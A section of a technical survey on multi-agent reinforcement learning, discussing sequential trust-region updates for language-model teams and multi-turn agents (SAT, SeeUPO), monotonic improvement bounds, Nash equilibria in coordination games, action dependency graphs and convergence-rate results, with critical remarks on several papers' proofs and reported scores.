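*SAT* (sequential agent tuning; Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential updates to teams of small language models that have no fixed roles and no coordinator. The models update in turn, each with its own KL limit $\delta_i$.

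The theory evaluates each model on new text from the partly updated team. Its theorem guarantees that one update changes the return by at least

$$L_i - \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\delta_i}{2}} - \frac{\zeta_i}{1-\gamma}$$

where $L_i$ is the predicted gain, $A_{\max}$ the largest advantage and $\zeta_i$ the error of the advantage estimates. Xie and colleagues also prove that an update can gain at most

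$$\frac{A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\delta_i}$$

Both the penalty and the largest possible gain are proportional to $\sqrt{\delta_i}$. Regardless of the KL limit, the penalty is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible gain, or 99 times at a discount factor of 0.99. The theorem can therefore guarantee an improvement only for discount factors below one half. The proof contains the same loose step as Sun and colleagues' bound for simultaneous updates. A version for finite data also subtracts a sampling error that does not shrink as the policy update gets smaller.

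The algorithm departs from the theory by collecting text once per round and reusing it for all models, with ratios capped at 1 as in A2PO. The term $\zeta_i$ includes the resulting error.

Xie and colleagues also claim a guarantee for replacing one model with a stronger one. Before the swap, they mix the new model's probabilities with the old model's until the mixture is within a KL limit of the old model. At the limit of 0.01 used in most of the experiments, the guarantee covers only a replacement that still behaves almost exactly like the old model.

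The main empirical claim is that a team of three models with four billion parameters each beats Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion, on the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025. The paper reports conflicting scores for the small team. In the main table, it scores 86.3% and 76.7%, against 81.4% and 72.9% for Qwen3-32B. In the text, 86.3% and 76.7% are a different team's scores, and the small team scores 70.3% and 63.4%. Only these lower figures fit the starting score in the replacement experiments, an average of 56.5 over three benchmarks. The small team therefore probably did worse than Qwen3-32B.

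The replacement experiments are more consistent. Swapping two of the three models for versions with eight billion parameters raised the average from 56.5 to 66.9, about the same as training that mixed team from scratch (66.5). Swapping in one larger model from another family, Llama, lowered the average slightly. Xie and colleagues also report that between 2.5% and 4.7% of first-round updates violated monotonicity. This may be a rare direct count of failed updates, but it is unclear what the percentages measure, because elsewhere the paper uses "violation rate" for the share of states that exceed the KL limit.

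### Turns of a conversation as agents

A language model that uses tools often works over several turns and usually receives a reward only at the end. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu et al., 2026) treats each turn as a separate agent whose action is the complete response. These agents share the final reward, so the sequential theory for cooperating agents applies to a single model.

Hu and colleagues were motivated by a flaw in GRPO on tasks with several turns. GRPO compares an attempt's reward with the average for the same prompt and gives every token the resulting advantage. That average is the right baseline only for the first turn. If a mistake in the first turn has made failure almost certain, a good second turn still gets a negative advantage. Hu and colleagues prove that combining this advantage estimate with PPO's clipping loses the guarantee of monotonic improvement on multi-turn tasks.

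SeeUPO updates the last of the $T$ turns first and works backwards. It passes a weight from turn to turn as HAPPO does from agent to agent, starting with $A$, the reward minus the average reward for the prompt:

$$M^{t} = r^t M^{t+1}, \qquad M^{T+1} = A$$

An early turn thus learns how well its response works with the improved later turns.

The guarantee comes from heterogeneous-agent mirror learning. It needs no penalty for a shift in the state distribution because the whole conversation counts as one joint action, with no later states to be affected. With exact ratios, the weighted objective therefore equals the true return. This holds for any order of the turns. Hu and colleagues use the reverse order to get a stronger result, convergence to the best possible policy.

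The difficulty now lies in the probability ratios, which are long products. A response can contain thousands of tokens, and its exact ratio has one factor per token. SeeUPO also multiplies the ratios of up to ten turns. It computes each turn's ratio with a method much like that of GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works with whole responses. GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps the result close to 1 but no longer corrects exactly for the change in policy.

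All turns in SeeUPO also share one network, so it has the same conflict between shared parameters and sequential updates as HAPPO, and the theorem does not cover this case.

Hu and colleagues tested SeeUPO on AppWorld, in which a model operates simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of a function-calling benchmark, BFCL v4. The table gives the average success rate over both, with four attempts per task:

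| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 30.2% |
| PPO | 42.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| GSPO | 37.4% | 39.3% |
| SeeUPO | 53.1% | 60.8% |

All methods used the same number of samples. GRPO and GSPO collapsed while training the older model on AppWorld, whereas SeeUPO remained stable in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The reverse order did best among the orders tested. These differences are large, but they may come as much from better credit assignment between turns as from the sequential updates, since SeeUPO changes both.

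## Where monotonic improvement ends: equilibria and optimal policies

If no update lowers the return, the return must eventually level off. A single agent with exact values then reaches the best policy it is allowed to use. Several agents that choose independently may instead settle on a joint policy that none of them can improve alone, even if a much better one exists.

### Why the return converges

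If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, no return exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so returns that never fall from one update to the next must converge. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, so at most 1,000 updates can raise the return by 0.1 or more.

This argument doesn't show how high the limit is. A return that starts at 5 and gains 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on converges to 7, even if 10 is possible. The policies may not converge, because they can keep moving between equally good alternatives. Convergence theorems therefore often concern limit points, which are joint policies that the sequence gets arbitrarily close to again and again.

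A joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi_*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise the shared return by changing its own policy alone:

$$J(\boldsymbol\pi_*) \ge J(\pi^i, \boldsymbol\pi_*^{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi^i$$

In a cooperative game, every optimal joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be far from optimal. With one agent, a policy is an equilibrium exactly when it is optimal.

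### The proof that limit points are equilibria

Kuba and colleagues prove that every limit point of their exact sequential algorithm is a Nash equilibrium. They assume that every order of the agents has a fixed positive probability in each round, and that every policy gives each action at least a small probability $\eta$. The proof has three steps:

1. **The gains disappear.** The return converges, so the gain per round tends to zero. Each agent's term in the lower bound is at least zero, so the first agent's term must also tend to zero. Every agent has a positive chance of going first, so at a limit point no agent can find a change whose predicted gain exceeds its KL penalty.

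2. **The penalty doesn't matter.** Suppose an agent could still gain in some state by shifting probability to a better action. The predicted gain is proportional to the shift, while the KL penalty has zero slope at the old policy. A small enough shift would then gain more than its penalty, which contradicts step 1.

3. **Each agent is optimal against the others.** Every agent now chooses the best actions in every state, given the others' policies. This is the Bellman optimality condition for the decision process that the agent faces, so no other policy of its own can do better.

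The random order matters in step 1 because only the first agent's term measures how much that agent could gain if the others kept their current policies. A later agent responds to teammates that have already changed theirs.

Step 2 requires every action to remain possible. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot in the two-room flat always picks the hall. Its return is 0, although always picking the kitchen would earn 10. If it changes to picking the kitchen with probability $b$, the predicted gain is $10b$, but the KL penalty is at least $360b$, so under the exact algorithm the robot never leaves the hall. If the robot starts by picking the kitchen 1% of the time, the penalty is quadratic for small steps, so the first update raises that probability by about 0.0003 and learning can proceed.

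Giving every action a positive probability also ensures that the agents visit every state they can reach, so a possible gain in any of those states has some weight in the objective. However, this requirement means that the theorem covers only equilibria among policies that keep exploring. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it does not bound the number of updates the agents need.

### A coordination game

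The left-or-right game from the background section shows how agents reach a poor equilibrium. Each agent chooses 0 (left) or 1 (right). The reward is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. Each agent initially chooses 1 with probability 0.2, so the expected return is $0.64 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 2 = 0.72$.

If the other agent chooses 1 with probability $q$, choosing 1 earns $2q$ and choosing 0 earns $1-q$. Choosing 1 is therefore better only if $q$ is above 1/3. At $q = 0.2$, the first agent to update switches to always choosing 0, which raises the return to 0.8. The second does the same, and the return rises to 1. Neither agent can now gain by switching alone, so the team stays at half the optimum. (If each agent had to keep choosing 1 at least 1% of the time, the return would stop at about 0.98.)

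Updating at the same time leads to the same result, so the order of updates isn't the cause. Nor would a joint objective help if the steps were small. If both agents raise their probability of choosing 1 from 0 to $x$, the return becomes

$$(1-x)^2 + 2x^2 = 1 - 2x + 3x^2$$

This is below 1 until $x$ exceeds 2/3. A method that never lowers the return would have to jump over the whole dip in one update.

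From other starting points, the update order can determine the outcome. Suppose agent 1 chooses 1 with probability 0.2 and agent 2 with probability 0.5. If agent 1 updates first, it switches to 1, agent 2 follows, and the return rises from 0.6 to 1 and then to 2. If agent 2 updates first, it switches to 0, and the return rises only to 0.8 and then to 1. The return improves monotonically in both cases, and if the order is random, either can happen.

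### Letting the second agent see the first one's action

The result changes if agent 2 observes agent 1's action before choosing its own. Its policy is then $\pi^2(a^2 \mid s, a^1)$, with a separate response to each action of agent 1. Suppose agent 2 initially chooses $a^2 = 1$ with probability 0.2 regardless of agent 1's action.

Agent 1 updates first and switches to action 0, as before. Agent 2 then learns to copy agent 1, because matching gives a higher return in both cases. The return is 1 after this round. In the next round, agent 2 will copy whatever agent 1 chooses, so action 0 would give agent 1 a return of 1 and action 1 would give it a return of 2. Agent 1 switches to action 1, and the team reaches the optimum.

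If agent 2 updates first, one round is enough. Agent 2 raises the return from 0.72 to 1.2 by copying, and agent 1 then raises it to 2. Hu and colleagues update the last turn of a conversation first for the same reason.

Agent 2 has to learn how to respond to an action that agent 1 may no longer choose. This is no problem with exact values. With sampled data, however, once agent 1 always chooses 0, agent 2 never sees a 1 and may keep its old response to it. Agent 1 would then get only 0.4 by choosing 1, so the team would stay at a return of 1. Letting agent 2 see agent 1's action therefore removes the bad equilibrium only if the agents also explore.

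The Multi-Agent Transformer applies this arrangement to whole teams, conditioning each agent's action on those of all earlier agents. It avoids noisy products of ratios and lets agents respond to one another as they act, but they must choose their actions in sequence at every time step and pass them to later agents.

### Which actions an agent has to see

With ten agents, letting everyone see all earlier actions requires 45 links between pairs of agents. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, show that fewer may be enough if the action value splits into terms for pairs of agents:

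$$Q(s,\mathbf a) = \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(s, a^i, a^j)$$

The pairs in this sum form a coordination graph. The agents choose in numerical order, and agent $i$ must see the action of every earlier agent that shares a pair with agent $i$ or with any agent after $i$. If each agent's policy is the best response to every combination of actions it might see, with the other policies fixed, the joint policy is globally optimal.

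For ten agents in a line, where only neighbours interact, each agent needs to see only the previous agent's action, which takes nine links. If one central agent interacts with nine others, nine links are also enough when the central agent chooses first, but all 45 possible links are necessary when it chooses last. Finding the order with the fewest links is computationally hard, so Ding and colleagues use a greedy rule.

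They illustrate the condition with three agents in a line, who earn 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action and agent 3 sees agent 2's, then agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will follow. If agent 2 instead sees the actions of agents 1 and 3, who don't see any other agent's action, the number of links is the same, but all three can remain at 1 because agents 1 and 3 would have to switch together.

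The condition concerns the action value, which includes future rewards. Even if every immediate reward depends on only two agents, their actions may affect states in which other agents interact, so the action value may not split in the same way.

In small games with several equilibria, Ding and colleagues found that policies with full or reduced sets of links reached the optimum, while independent policies often stopped at worse equilibria. Results in larger environments were less clear. On a grid of nine traffic lights, agents that saw other agents' actions learned faster, but their final results were only slightly better. On the StarCraft map MMM2, adding a few links improved the value-based method QMIX, but adding all links made it worse than using none. The pairs on this map were chosen artificially, so the theorem does not cover that test. Extra inputs can also make a policy harder to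 learn, even if they make a better policy possible.

### How fast the methods converge

For a single agent, the performance difference identity rules out stopping at a suboptimal policy, because if a better policy exists, some action in some state must have a positive advantage. In the coordination game, for a single agent controlling both choices, switching from two 0s to two 1s has an advantage of 1.

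*Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier results that add convergence rates to this argument. In 2019, Liu and colleagues proved that a slightly modified PPO with neural networks approaches the global optimum, with a gap proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ updates. In 2020, Shani and colleagues proved a similar rate for a version of TRPO that learns from samples, and a faster one for a regularised objective. Liu and colleagues' proof requires networks with far more parameters than usual, while Shani and colleagues assume that the agent's experience sufficiently covers the states that matter.

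Zhao and colleagues extend the result to teams in which each agent sees the actions of all earlier agents. They start from a version of the performance difference identity that compares the current joint policy with an optimal one:

$$(1-\gamma)\big[J(\boldsymbol\pi_*) - J(\boldsymbol\pi)\big] = \sum_{m=1}^N \mathbb E_{s,\,a^{1:m-1} \sim \boldsymbol\pi_*}\Big[\sum_{a^m}\big(\pi_*^m - \pi^m\big)\,Q^{1:m}(s, a^{1:m})\Big]$$

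Here $J$ averages over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run, and $\pi_*^m$ and $\pi^m$ are agent $m$'s probabilities of $a^m$, given the state and the earlier agents' actions. Those earlier actions come from the optimal policy, so to close the gap, agent $m$ must respond well to actions that its teammates may rarely take now. An agent that sees those actions can learn a separate response to each, but an independent agent has a single response, which it fits to what its teammates usually do now. In the coordination game, that response is to choose 0.

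Each agent in turn maximises its estimated action value minus a KL penalty, measured from the new policy to the old one. With exact updates, the gap to the optimum after $K$ rounds is at most a constant times

$$\frac{NB}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{K}}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions per agent and $B$ a limit on the action values. For two agents with two actions each, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, $B$ is 10. Leaving out the constant, the gap falls to 1 after about 28,000 rounds. The bound applies to a policy drawn at random from all rounds, so it is a statement about their average quality and does not imply that each round improves on the last.

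The theorem multiplies the errors from inexact updates by factors that measure how poorly the current policies cover the optimal policy's states and actions, so the same estimation error has a larger effect when exploration is limited. Zhao and colleagues also assume policies that apply a softmax to a linear score, so the theorem doesn't cover the Multi-Agent Transformer.

For independent agents, Le and Ta state a rate of

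$$\frac{\bar\epsilon\sqrt{N\ln|\mathcal A|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}$$

up to a constant, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the largest advantage under any joint policy. This limits how much any one agent could still gain by changing its policy alone, which is a different quantity from the gap to the optimum. Their method caps the earlier agents' ratio product at 1, so the result would show that the cap does not prevent convergence.

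However, the printed proof establishes less than this. It bounds the average gain over all rounds from switching to one fixed alternative policy, but an equilibrium requires that no alternative helps in the round the agents end up using. Suppose two agents earn 1 when their choices match, and they cycle through all four combinations of 0 and 1. They match half the time, and an agent that always chose the same number would also match half the time, so no fixed alternative helps on average. Yet in the two rounds where their choices differ, either agent could gain 1 by switching.

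The proof also has a gap in games with several states. It bounds the average gain in each state, but then weights the states by how often the agents visit them, and those weights change as the other agents learn. The agents may visit a state often in the same rounds in which its gain is large. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem because their weights come from the fixed optimal policy.

| Method | What it approaches | Rate | What each agent needs when acting |
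|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent variants of TRPO and PPO | Global optimum | $1/\sqrt K$ | The state |
| Kuba and colleagues | Nash equilibrium | None given | The state |
| Le and Ta | Approximate Nash equilibrium | $1/\sqrt K$, with gaps in the proof | The state |
| Zhao and colleagues | Global optimum | $1/\sqrt K$ | The state and all earlier actions |
| Ding and colleagues | Global optimum | Finite number of updates | The state and some earlier actions |

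The method in the last row stores a separate action for every state and every combination of visible actions. It also assumes that the best action is always unique or that agents keep their old action in a tie.

### Whether independent agents can reach the optimum

Le and Ta call it an open question whether trust-region methods with independent agents can converge to a globally optimal policy. In the coordination game, the exact sequential algorithm fails to do so from some starting policies. Le and Ta's algorithm starts from uniformly random policies, which would lead to the optimum in that game because each agent would choose action 1 with probability 0.5, above the threshold of 1/3. But if each agent has three interchangeable versions of action 0, a uniform policy chooses action 1 with probability only 0.25, and the agents again end with a return of 1.

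A positive answer therefore requires restricting the game or changing the method. One restriction follows from the theorem of Ding and colleagues. If the action value is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent, then no agent needs to see another's action, and every Nash equilibrium is optimal. The coordination game does not meet this condition, because the value of each agent's action depends on the other's choice.

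Another possibility is to let the agents see earlier actions only while they are learning. Le and Ta object that agents with such policies cannot act separately, but they can if all agents see the full state and their final policies are deterministic. Agent 2 can then work out agent 1's action from the state and a copy of agent 1's policy, without a message. In the coordination game, the trained agents would both choose 1.

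This approach fails when agents have different observations, because agent 2 cannot reconstruct a choice that depends on something only agent 1 saw. Agent 1's action may also carry information that agent 2 has no other way to get. Amato knows of no method that learns an optimal joint policy without a model in this harder case.

### When agents have different rewards

Without a shared reward, it is unclear even what counts as improvement. If one agent's gain is always the other's loss, no update can raise both returns. Maximising the sum of the rewards, as Li and He do, cannot guide the updates either, because the sum is always zero.

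Kuba and colleagues mention a different approach by Wen and colleagues, from 2021, which adapts PPO by analysing a meta-game between the agents' policies. In the simplest meta-game, each agent either keeps its old policy or accepts its own trust-region step. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice.

The following table shows this for two agents that choose numbers $a^1$ and $a^2$, again with steps of length 1. In the cooperative version, both agents receive $a^1a^2$, and their means start at $-0.25$ and $0.25$. In the competitive version, agent 1 receives $a^1a^2$, agent 2 receives $-a^1a^2$, and both means start at 0.5.

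| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Shared return, cooperative | Agent 1's return, competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | $-0.0625$ | $0.25$ |
| Updates | Keeps | $0.1875$ | $0.75$ |
| Keeps | Updates | $0.1875$ | $-0.25$ |
| Updates | Updates | $-0.5625$ | $-0.75$ |

In the cooperative version, at equilibrium, either exactly one agent updates or each updates with probability 0.25, which gives an expected return of 0. Every equilibrium improves on the starting return. The same is true for any two agents with a shared reward, provided each agent's update would help on its own. An agent that keeps its old policy then gets at least the starting return whatever the other does, so no equilibrium can be worse than the start.

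The argument fails with three agents. Suppose any single update helps, any two together do serious harm, and adding the third reduces that harm but doesn't eliminate it. Then it is an equilibrium for all three agents to update, even though the result is worse than the starting point. Kuba and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' method handles only two agents because Nash equilibria are too hard to compute for more.

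In the competitive version, agent 2 does better by updating whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1's best reply is to keep its old policy. Agent 1's return falls from 0.25 to $-0.25$, but it would have fallen to $-0.75$ if agent 1 had updated too. At the equilibrium, therefore, neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice, but an agent can still lose return when the other improves.
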